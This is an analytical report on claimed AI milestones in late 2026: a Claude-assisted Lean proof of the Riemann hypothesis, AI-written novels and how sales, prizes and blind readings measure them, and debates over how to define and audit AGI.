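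Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* reports that experts think the proof has held up, despite a widely shared objection that the code doesn't prove the Riemann hypothesis at all. The comparison with Mathlib's statement was designed to catch exactly this fault.

A Lean check shows that a theorem follows from the axioms. It doesn't show who thought of the ideas, whether they are new or why the theorem is true. It also can't show whether the theorem is the one people cared about most, as the forced version of Navier–Stokes illustrates.

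Early reports said the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later explained that the figure was a joke he hadn't expected anyone to take literally, but Forshaw's article still repeated it on 4 December. The 17 million lines of code are also a poor guide to the size of the argument, since one team reportedly cut them to about 76,000.

### How much people contributed

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, but denied that it means AGI has arrived. He argues that AGI would not have needed a human mathematician to guide the work. In his view, Alpöge, an expert in both number theory and AI, drove a deeply collaborative process that lasted months.

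The table compares what people did in the three main cases.

| | Forced Navier–Stokes | October manuscripts | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's researchers | Not stated in full, but Alpöge directed the work |
| Mathematical ideas from people | None that OpenAI reports, beyond published work | Reportedly none beyond the prompt in nearly all cases | Alpöge chose which ideas to combine and where to apply them |
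| Other guidance | Researchers moved agents between problems and shared findings among groups | Reportedly none in nearly all cases | Alpöge worked with Claude throughout |
| AI effort | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | One agent for most results | An unreleased version of Claude, over about six weeks |

The October results come closest to a machine working alone, but none of the problems was as famous as the other two. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers acted more like managers than mathematicians. They asked separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove the result, and used Codex to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the agents autonomous but also says they worked under the mathematicians' direction. Both descriptions are fair, and software could probably take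 over much of that direction.

Alpöge's contribution to the Riemann proof was mathematical. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not solve the Riemann hypothesis when asked, although it improved a related result. This suggests Alpöge's guidance mattered, but he also had a newer result from OpenAI to build on and perhaps a better model. Nobody has published a comparison that separates these effects. Nearly everything known about who did what comes from Alpöge himself, an Anthropic employee who announced the proof in the same week as the company's stock-market flotation. Because the proof was checked in Lean, readers don't have to trust him about the theorem, but the check can't confirm his account of how much Claude contributed.

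Marcus's inference is too strong. Human mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so a system as able as a good professional mathematician would presumably have needed help too. Claude's need for guidance therefore doesn't show that it is not an AGI. But the result could prove that Claude is an AGI only if Claude had achieved it alone, which it didn't.

### A proof that nobody fully understands

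Mathematicians' strongest complaint was that Alpöge had released a proof without an explanation. The Algorithmic Bridge collected several reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof does not answer it at all. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Fields Medallist James Maynard of Oxford University thought the result could be among the greatest in mathematics once people had understood it.

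According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge conceded that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no academic journal had published a complete account for human readers by December. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has circulated a draft explanation of the methods.

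De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians need more from a proof than certainty. They say that, for most of history, proving a theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true and passing them on to others. Mathematicians can check a formal proof without first understanding the argument, so they may have to decide what they want from proofs.

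The lack of a clear explanation is a good reason not to call the mathematicians' work finished, but it is only weak evidence about the system's ability. A result can be a great achievement before anyone else understands it, and the author is not at fault if the argument is hard. However, a human mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis would normally be able to give a lecture about it. Alpöge wrote that he did not want to attach a "slop writeup" to the problem and could not produce anything readable himself. If Claude could have written a clear explanation, he would have had good reason to publish it. The missing explanation is therefore some evidence that Claude is much weaker at explaining mathematics than at finding proofs, though a good explanation may yet appear.

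### Whether the ability carries over

Marcus also argues that the result depended on resources that other fields, such as biology, business and robotics, lack. Mathlib contains over two million lines of formal mathematics, built up over years, and Lean can check whether a proof is valid. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an amazing feat that didn't generalise to much else.

A system that is usually wrong can be very useful in mathematics, where Lean can check its answers, but useless in medicine. Suppose a system finds the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. In 10,000 attempts it will produce about ten right answers, and Lean can pick them out. A doctor given 10,000 suggested treatments has no such tool, and a treatment chosen at random would be right 0.1 per cent of the time.

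The comparison with Deep Blue is too harsh, because Claude models are not limited to mathematics. OpenAI's account also doesn't mention Lean until after the agents had found their proof, which suggests that they could judge their own reasoning reasonably well without it. But the agents could run code, so they may have used a proof checker along the way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, agrees with Marcus that checking matters but draws a more alarming conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better. Many tasks outside mathematics have good tests, such as making a program run faster or designing a chip that uses less power. But many ordinary jobs don't, and success on the testable ones would not be enough for roughly human breadth.

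Others drew conclusions about intelligence in general. Elon Musk said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had arrived. Yann LeCun replied that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that could not learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, argued that AI had exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field, and that models still fell short elsewhere because they lacked specialised knowledge and context. Wang assumes that whatever is hardest for people is also hardest for machines, as people once assumed about chess.

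### Which conditions people had set in advance

Yudkowsky calls the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and says that no other mathematical result had been named so often in advance as a warning sign. He argues that this distinguishes it from earlier successes, where one could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI solved just happened to be easy for it.

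His argument is statistically sound. Suppose there are 1,000 famous open problems and a system has a 0.5 per cent chance of solving each. It then has about a 99 per cent chance of solving at least one, and its developers can announce whichever one it solved. But its chance of solving a problem named beforehand is still only 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's successes in September and October came from trying many problems, so this selection affects them more than it affects the Riemann proof.

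It is less clear that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test of AGI. Understanding AI notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but in his story an AI turns the solar system into a giant computer because somebody asked it to prove the hypothesis. Bostrom used it as an example of a harmless-sounding goal, and the story gives no reason to think that proving it requires general intelligence. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers to estimate when AI would reach many milestones, including solving a Millennium problem, but didn't ask whether solving one would amount to AGI.

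The proof came earlier than expected. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. A week before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was still 2035. People misjudged how hard the problem was for AI, as they had with the Putnam competition, but this does not show that solving it requires general intelligence.

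In March Terence Tao, another Fields Medallist, had given a reason to expect that it would. He said that mathematicians prize such problems because they are fairly sure that solving them requires a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields. Marcus has not heard of any new technique in the proof. Alpöge describes new ideas and a method that carries an argument from functions to whole numbers, which sounds like the new connection Tao had in mind. Mathematicians will not be able to judge this until someone explains the proof.

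People have since proposed further conditions. The mathematician Olle Häggström reports that, less than a week after the announcement, a fellow researcher told him that AI lacks real creativity because no AI has come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. But The Algorithmic Bridge had already made the same point in August, writing that solving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't make one Riemann". The table shows where each condition came from and whether anyone had linked it to the Riemann hypothesis before 20 November.

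| Condition | Earlier source | Attached to the Riemann hypothesis beforehand? | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct solution | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| New mathematics or a new connection | Tao, March 2026 | Yes, as an expectation | Unclear |
| The ability to pose such a problem | The Algorithmic Bridge, August 2026 | Yes | No |
| No human guidance | OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems" | Not explicitly | No |
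| An explanation by the system of how it worked and why it chose the problem | Deutsch, September 2025 | No, he was discussing quantum gravity | No |
| Similar ability in fields without a checker | Marcus, October 2026 | No, he was discussing OpenAI's manuscripts | Unknown |
| People understand the proof | Clay's rules, which require general acceptance | Only for the prize | No |

Most of the later conditions therefore predate November 2026, though people often took them from other discussions and applied them to the Riemann proof only after it had appeared. People who asked for general ability all along can reasonably keep asking for it. But anyone who had said that a machine would need general intelligence even to help prove the Riemann hypothesis now has to accept that Claude has it or admit that the prediction was wrong, as people had to do about chess after 1997.

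## Writing a bestselling novel: what sales, prizes and blind readings measure

Software can check a Lean proof but can't determine whether a novel is good, so people who propose a bestselling novel as evidence of AGI rely on readers to judge it. A novelist has to keep characters, plot and tone consistent over perhaps 90,000 words and hold the attention of strangers. Writing such a book is a plausible test of broad ability, but books also sell for reasons that have little to do with the writing.

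It is also hard to find out whether a machine wrote a particular book, because a novelist who uses a chatbot may lose a publishing contract if discovered. Companies whose models prove theorems, by contrast, want to publicize it. An AI-written bestseller could already exist without anyone being able to confirm it.

### How a bestseller list is compiled

The New York Times list, the best known, is an estimate that also involves editorial judgement. According to the newspaper's notes on its method, booksellers report their weekly sales in confidence, and staff weight these to represent the whole country. Outsiders don't know which shops report or how staff weight the figures. When Michigan Public (2019) tried to explain the list, it had to ask publishers for educated guesses.

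If the sample covers half of chain-store sales but only a tenth of sales at independent shops, each reported sale needs a weight of two at a chain and ten at an independent for the list to represent the country. A buyer who knew which independents reported could then push a book up the list with a fifth as many copies as at chains.

In 2017 somebody exploited the sample. *Handbook for Mortals*, by an unknown author with a new publisher, entered the young-adult list at number one with hardly any reviews. According to Jane Friedman's *Gaming the New York Times Bestseller List*, a caller had been asking shops whether they reported to the Times and placing bulk orders with those that did. The Times removed the book from the list after other writers raised concerns.

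Bulk buying has been a problem for the *New York Times* bestseller list for decades. In 1995 it emerged that two business writers had hired a firm to buy large numbers of copies of their book, *The Discipline of Market Leaders* (New England Public Media, 2026). That year the paper began printing a dagger next to books with bulk sales. Editors decide whether to count those sales, and a book with a dagger keeps its place. Donald Trump Jr.'s *Triggered* made the list with a dagger in 2019.

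The paper also says in its notes that it doesn't track textbooks, perennial sellers or e-books that only one retailer sells, among other kinds of book. The e-book rule could exclude AI fiction, because Amazon generally requires self-publishers who join its subscription service, Kindle Unlimited, to sell the e-book nowhere else. A machine-written romance could therefore outsell every e-book on the Times list and never appear on it. In 1983 William Peter Blatty, the author of *The Exorcist*, sued the paper for leaving out a novel that he said had sold enough copies. The Times argued that the list was editorial content, not a mathematically objective count, and won the case.

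Other lists use other methods and often differ, so a bet on a "bestseller" has to name the list. In August 2026 H. M. Wolfe's *Daggermouth* was first in hardcover fiction on the Publishers Weekly list in WTOP News' *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW* (2026), but it was not among the ten hardcover novels in the Los Angeles Times' *The week's bestselling books, August 9* (2026).

### Fame, marketing and curiosity

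In April 2013 the detective novel *The Cuckoo's Calling* appeared under the name Robert Galbraith. It got good reviews and sold about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain in its first few months. In July a newspaper revealed that J. K. Rowling had written it, and within days the same text was at the top of the bestseller lists. A mediocre machine-written manuscript would probably reach the list on advance orders alone if a famous thriller writer put her name to it, while an excellent one published under an unknown name would probably sell very little.

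Readers are also curious about books that AI wrote or is suspected of writing. In September 2026 an anonymous account accused the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien of using AI to write his first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), which he denies. 1news.az's *Novel by writer accused of using AI tops sales* reports that French sales rose from 12,506 copies to 18,254 the following week, making it the country's bestselling novel. Kommersant's *Нейросеть на главной полке* adds that some independent bookshops displayed it prominently in support, and that critics who had not planned to read it bought a copy to judge for themselves. The book had already won a prize from the retailer Fnac and was a contender for the Goncourt, so the scandal may explain only part of the increase.

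Suspicion that AI wrote a book can also keep it out of the shops. In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, after the New York Times approached it with evidence that AI had written much of the text (Somers, 2026, *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated*). Hachette also withdrew the British edition, which had sold 1,800 print copies, as The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use* reports. The novel had received positive early reviews and thousands of ratings on Goodreads (The Washington Times, 2026), so a lack of interest from readers does not explain the cancellation.

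### AI-written novels by December 2026

No novel acknowledged by its author or publisher as mostly AI-written is known to have reached the New York Times bestseller list or a comparable national one. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers forecast when AI could write fiction "good enough" for that list, but a book can be good enough without making the list.

Authors have openly published AI-written novels since at least 2023, when the Canadian writer Stephen Marche used ChatGPT and other tools to produce a detective story, *Death of an Author*. Wired headlined its article on the book *AI Wrote 95 Percent of This Murder Mystery*. The magazine's review, *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels*, praised the book as the best example so far of writing with such a tool, but also called it clearly the work of an astute author. Marche chose the prompts and decided which paragraphs to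 keep, so the 95 per cent figure, which counts only words, understates his share of the work.

The most productive author to admit using AI is a South African who writes as Coral Hart. She says she has published more than 370 novels with AI since February 2025 and sold over a million copies, and that one book reached Amazon's top 100, according to iAfrica's *South African Author Says She Has Published 370 AI-Assisted Novels*. Nobody has verified these figures, and earlier in 2026 the New York Times put her sales at about 50,000 copies. Hart writes the concept, characters and chapter outlines herself. She says models can now draft a whole novel in one go but that the first drafts "aren't good", so other models edit them in several rounds before a human proofreader rewrites parts.

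The best-known prizewinning novel containing AI text is by Rie Qudan, who won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most important literary awards, in January 2024 for a book published in English as *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. Qudan said she had taken about 5 per cent of the book word for word from a chatbot, and that she used this text for the answers a chatbot gives to an architect in the story. The prize is therefore evidence that a good novelist can find a use for machine-written sentences, but almost no evidence about whether a machine can write a novel.

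The facts of the remaining cases are in dispute. Counter Craft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel* reports that Ballard says an acquaintance she hired to edit *Shy Girl* had used AI. In November 2026 Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denied using AI to write *Wild Horse Country*. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that she wrote it herself.

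*Daggermouth* matters most of these cases because it has the strongest sales. Wolfe first self-published it as an e-book. According to Will Oremus's Atlantic article, translated in Annabaa's *أول رواية مكتوبة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل قوائم الأكثر مبيعًا؟*, the novel spent months on the USA Today list, and Simon & Schuster paid a seven-figure sum for it and a sequel. Barnes & Noble's *Daggermouth* page calls the hardcover an instant number one New York Times bestseller. Oremus also reported that Pangram, a program that tries to recognise AI text, had given the book a score of 60 per cent. Wolfe denies using AI, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) quotes Oremus as writing that there was "no definitive proof" that she had. The blogger bought a copy because of the controversy.

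### What a detector score is worth

The score for *Daggermouth* comes from the research for *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* by Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026). They ran Pangram on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels from Amazon and matched the results to daily sales. Pangram divides a book into passages and labels each one. A book's score is the share of passages with any label other than "Human Written", so a score of 60 per cent doesn't mean that a chatbot wrote 60 per cent of the words.

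A computer scientist whom Oremus quotes called it "almost statistically impossible" for a wholly human book to get such a score. Pangram's reported false-positive rate is 0.04 per cent. If a book has 300 passages and the errors are independent, about one human-written book in eight would have a passage wrongly flagged, and 180 in a single book would be virtually impossible. But the errors may not be independent, because a style that triggers one false flag will probably trigger more throughout the book. If this happened to only one author in 1,000, a sample of 14,419 books would contain about 14 such cases. A high score is good reason to suspect AI use, but it is much weaker evidence than a Lean check. Pangram can also miss AI text, as the reading experiments below show.

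The figures for the whole market are more reliable than the score for any one book, because occasional errors affect them less. Books that scored above 25 per cent, the AI group, were 20 per cent of titles and 12.1 per cent of sales. Books with no detected AI text were 62.9 per cent of titles and 71.7 per cent of sales, so the average book in the AI group sold a little over half as many copies as the average book without any. Among the top 5 per cent of sellers, 10 per cent were in the AI group. The group's most successful book still sold 80,431 copies in a year, and the group's share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026.

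None of the 14,419 books disclosed whether it contained AI text, so buyers were not choosing them out of curiosity about a machine author. But the study can't measure how much people planned and rewrote the books. One of the five largest publishers supplied the sales data, and publishers stand to benefit from evidence that AI harms the market for books.

### Blind readings of short passages

A blind reading removes the influence of the author's name, the marketing and any prejudice about machines. In the most careful experiment, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 people from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing (MFAs) to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prizewinning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the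 author's style and a detailed summary of what should happen in the new passage.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short extracts, had a model summarise each one, and trained GPT-4o to turn the summary back into the extract. They left the passages that the test summaries described out of the training.

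The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage and, in separate comparisons that also showed the original author's passage, the one closer to that author's style. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI passage, where 50 per cent means no preference.

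| Readers | Question | Model with instructions only | Model fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The paper reports odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than percentages. For trained writers judging the fine-tuned model's style, the ratio is 8.16. This is the odds of choosing the AI passage (0.74 ÷ 0.26, or about 2.85) divided by the odds of choosing the human one (0.26 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.35). The writers chose the AI passage about 2.85 times as often as the human one, not eight times. The percentages for models given only instructions are also converted from odds ratios.

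Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect as AI-written. The detector Pangram identified 97 per cent of the passages from models given only instructions, but 3 per cent of those from the fine-tuned models. The median cost of fine-tuning and generating text was $81 per author.

The experiment had human writers imitate famous authors, and it left the authors' own passages out of the comparison of writing quality. The fine-tuned model had trained on everything an author had published, while the trained writers may have seen only 20 samples. Everyone was told what should happen in the passage, so the experiment measured the quality of the prose but not the ability to invent plot and character. The success of a cheap model specialised in one author's voice suggests that a narrow system can write good short passages, just as one can play good chess. Doing well at this length is therefore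 weak evidence of general intelligence.

The result depended on the judges as much as on the model. Models given only instructions lost clearly among trained writers but won among general readers. The trained writers also agreed with each other far more about writing quality. In that part of the experiment, they scored 0.41 and the general readers 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If general readers hardly agree on which passage is better, a small majority among them is weak evidence of quality.

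Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54 per cent preferred the AI ones. With so many readers, chance can't explain the result, but they chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical, and 54 per cent is close to an even split.

Smaller studies need more caution. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), a study of scripts for short dramas, a professional screenwriter preferred the AI version to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs. Coin tosses would favour the AI at least that often about 30 per cent of the time. Two of the study's five readers were also its authors.

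### What changes at the length of a novel

Researchers can now generate whole books but have hardly begun to test them on readers. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) describes AI-written books averaging 49,000 words. Annotators judged each book from five random passages, and their agreement was only 0.17 on a scale similar to the one above. The ratings were meant mainly to confirm that the text was reasonable, and the researchers attribute the low agreement partly to the length of the books. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) extends the approach to several languages. Two volunteers judged each book, again from five passages, and the paper describes this assessment as limited.

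Reading five passages can show whether a novel's sentences are good, but it is a poor way to find the faults that matter most in a long story. Suppose a character dies in one of a book's 100 passages and is alive again in another. A random sample of five has about a 0.2 per cent chance (5/100 × 4/99) of including both, while a reader of the whole book would probably notice the contradiction.

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) had people score 15 complete AI stories, five from each of three systems. The best system, which keeps a structured record of the story's world and of what each character knows, averaged 84.5 out of 100, against about 80 for the other two. Two readers of the same story typically differed by 7.5 points on plot and 9 on style, so a four-point lead on so few stories is not conclusive. An automatic judge gave scores 5.7 points higher on average, and its ranking of the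 stories matched people's least well on style and creativity, with a correlation of 0.38. Language models are therefore not yet a good substitute for human judges of fiction. The study included no human-written stories, so it doesn't show whether 84.5 is good by the standard of published novels.

No published experiment seems to have had readers compare whole AI-written novels with whole human ones without knowing which was which. The market data are the nearest substitute, and they show that some books with a lot of detected AI text hold readers' interest well enough to sell, at least in genres whose readers like familiar plots.

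### Sales, juries and blind readers as thresholds

A test based on sales, prizes or blind readings can be made precise, for example by naming a bestseller list and a year, a prize, or a panel of readers and a winning margin. Some bets require "Pulitzer-caliber" writing without having the Pulitzer jury judge it. Even a precise test can give the wrong answer. In the table, a false positive is a pass by a system that can't write a good novel on its own, and a false negative is a failure by a system that can.

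| Threshold | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| The novel reaches a named bestseller list | A weak AI novel gets there through bulk orders, as *Handbook for Mortals* did | An excellent AI novel under an unknown name sells 1,500 copies, as *The Cuckoo's Calling* did at first |
| The novel wins a named prize | People credit the machine with a book like Qudan's, in which it wrote about 5 per cent | The jury drops an excellent book because it suspects AI, as the Goncourt Academy dropped Orélien's after the accusation |
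| Blind readers prefer it to a human novel | A fine-tuned model wins on 450-word passages but can't sustain a plot | A strange and original AI novel loses to a smoother one of a familiar kind |

Sales are the easiest measure to check and the least informative about the writing. Prize juries read whole books, but they usually know who the author is, and because a prize has one winner, nearly all good novels don't win each year.

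Buyers and juries may also reward different kinds of prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each book consisted of unusual phrases of five or more words that also appear in a few earlier books. The average was 41.6 per cent for bestselling self-published novels with a lot of detected AI text, 37.2 per cent for those with none, and 19.1 per cent for books that had won or been nominated for major literary awards. Such overlap doesn't prove copying, and the comparison mixes genre fiction with literary fiction. But on this measure the AI-heavy bestsellers were much closer to other bestsellers than to the prize books, so an AI that reached a bestseller list might still be far from winning a prize.

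Of the three measures, only blind reading hides the author's name from the people judging the text. The organisers can also establish provenance by generating the novels themselves and recording every instruction they give. The obstacle is time, because a 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read at 250 words a minute, so comparing two takes twelve. An experiment with 90 pairs and three readers for each would need 3,240 hours of reading, or about $49,000 at the $15 an hour that Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon paid their general readers. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars on a single theorem, so an AI laboratory could easily afford this experiment.

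## Whether task thresholds are too subjective, and how to write better ones

A blind reading could show that people prefer a machine's novel to a human one, but it would settle whether the machine is AGI only for those who had agreed in advance to accept the result. Some critics think every threshold has this limit, however carefully worded, because "AGI" doesn't refer to anything definite enough to test.

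### What "human-level" leaves open

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives the most formal version of this criticism. People differ in ability, schooling, culture and the tools they use, so "human-level" doesn't identify a particular person or group. The phrase also doesn't specify which tasks count or how much time and money anyone may spend on them. Majumdar argues that choosing a typical person wouldn't solve the problem, because people are good mainly at what their surroundings demand.

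Majumdar therefore treats AGI as a statement with blanks to fill in:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the system, T is the set of tasks, μ gives the probability that each task comes up, Π is the scoring method, and B is a budget for computing, memory, time, attempts and tools. The main result is that a claim of AGI that leaves these unspecified is undefined, so it is neither true nor false.

Suppose a system succeeds at 95 per cent of office tasks and at 10 per cent of tasks that need a body. If 90 per cent of the tasks in a test are office work and the rest need a body, it succeeds 86.5 per cent of the time. If only 40 per cent are office work, it succeeds 44 per cent of the time. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, whether the system counts as an AGI depends on the mix of tasks.

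The result is correct, but it is less damaging than it sounds. Chollet had already said that generality always means generality over some range of tasks. Similarly, a man of 1.90 metres is tall in most countries and short among professional basketball players, but the word "tall" is still useful. The result shows that people who write a threshold have to specify the range of tasks, but it doesn't show that they can't do so.

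Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, if the change brings in tasks at which the system fails badly. How much this matters depends on how one measures the change. One of the paper's two measures, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two mixes give to the same group of tasks. By that measure, a change of 1 percentage point can raise a system's failure rate by at most 1 point. If the limit is 5 per cent, a system that fails 2 per cent of the time keeps its status under any change smaller than 3 points. Only a system right at the limit can lose its status through an arbitrarily small change.

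The other measure also accounts for how different the tasks are, so two mixes count as close if one contains slightly altered versions of the other's tasks. Small changes by this measure can disrupt a model's performance, as rare forced detours did for the taxi model trained on shortest routes. Threshold writers can allow for this by including altered tasks in the mix.

Another result is that no computer program can certify AGI without ever making a mistake. It resembles a theorem Henry Rice proved in the 1950s, which rules out a program that can always correctly determine whether any other program behaves in a given way. But an examiner judging one system doesn't need a program that works on all of them. Similarly, nobody can write software that predicts, for every possible program, whether it will finish running, yet programmers know that many particular programs do. Testing a system on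 a sample of tasks is enough to put an upper limit on its failure rate.

Another reason for doubt is that "intelligent" is a word of praise as well as a description. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts, including art and democracy, "essentially contested" because people keep disagreeing about them however much evidence they share. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones applies this idea to AGI and predicts that better AI systems will not, by themselves, end the argument over its definition.

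Institutions nevertheless decide contested questions for limited purposes. In 1928 an American customs court ruled that Constantin Brancusi's *Bird in Space*, a slender bronze with no head, feet or feathers, was a work of art and therefore free of import duty. The ruling settled the tax but did not end the philosophical debate about what counts as art.

### A destination without a border

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the lack of an agreed definition is a minor part of the problem. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, written after OpenAI released o3 in 2025, they argue that although AGI is supposed to be momentous, it wouldn't be obvious that somebody had built it, because nothing changes suddenly at any level of ability. Even a system that passed an agreed threshold would need many other innovations around it before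 it had much effect. They conclude that a company's declaration that it has built AGI, by whatever definition, gives businesses, policymakers and safety researchers no reason to act differently.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, compares reaching AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. From far away the destination is clear and everyone agrees on the direction, but it is hard to say exactly when the driver has arrived.

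An AGI threshold can be exact and still fail because it measures something people don't care about. The Bay Area, for example, is officially defined as the nine counties that touch San Francisco Bay. A driver from Sacramento enters it just after the town of Davis, among farm fields some 70 miles from San Francisco. Everyone can agree on when the car crosses that line, but almost no passenger would say they had arrived in the Bay Area.

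Huang's declaration was a small test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. Three days later, Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that investors didn't care. This fits the claim, but investors may not have believed Huang, or may have bought shares long before because they expected such news.

Their argument counts strongly against treating AGI as a single event that will happen one day. A threshold can still be useful, just as a health service can invite everyone for a check-up at 40 even though no event marks the start of middle age.

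### One system judged by seven definitions

A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The society, which runs a research conference and a journal, found that no test was generally accepted and that many had never been tried on Astra. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to originate something that its designers can't account for.

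The society also warned against crediting Astra with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, because a different model found it. A company may have several systems that together can do nearly everything, even though none of them is general on its own.

The table compares Astra with seven definitions. Most of the verdicts are inferences from published results, because few of the people who proposed these definitions have scored Astra against them.

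| Definition | Is Astra an AGI? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Plays Turing's game as well as a person | Probably | GPT-4.5 managed a five-minute version with a borrowed persona |
| Expert-level ability in several fields (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | They said that earlier models already qualified |
| At least as good as the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks (Google DeepMind's "competent" level) | Disputed | Nobody has agreed on the list of tasks |
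| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | Nobody has listed and weighed the work |
| No task remains that is easy for people and hard for AI (Chollet) | Not shown | How long and how cleverly people search |
| Full marks on ten abilities of an educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Almost certainly not | A system must store new memories without outside help |
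| Eight of ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet | Not shown | A panel has to rule on each task |

Chen and colleagues could agree with Hendrycks and colleagues on every score Astra has received and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because the two groups define AGI differently. Expert results are enough for Chen's group, while Hendrycks's group would withhold the label for missing memory alone. No further test of Astra would resolve this.

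Two people who both accept OpenAI's charter, by contrast, may disagree because they lack facts. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests work automation. To learn which score is more typical, somebody would have to test Astra on a fair sample of paid work and compare it with the people who do that work. Even then, the result could depend on the testers' choice of harness, which made a large difference to ARC Prize's result.

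Each side accuses the other of changing the definition. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to Chen and colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments. They treat definitions based on benchmark scores or economically useful work as later dilutions. They are right that breadth came first, but the link to economically useful work is older than they suggest. In 1997, Gubrud already expected such machines to do industrial and military work.

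*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, makes the opposite accusation. It complains that Marcus helped write the ten-ability definition but answered Huang with the harder tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint is fair about those tasks. But Astra almost certainly falls short of the ten-ability definition too, so using it would not have supported Huang's claim.

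### Auditing a definition

Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for people, such as government officials, who have to decide whether to rely on somebody else's definition of AGI. They use five criteria to score how well the definition would serve for judging public claims, and then examine the interests behind it.

Scoring should make a definition's assumptions explicit. Whether a system is "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" depends on which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side may use. The ten-ability definition handles these points much better than OpenAI's charter. It uses a well-educated adult as the comparison, lists the abilities with their weights, and forbids workarounds. The charter doesn't specify whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones.

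The audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies a system, who can check the verdict from outside, and who can change the definition later. The table applies the audit to the same two definitions.

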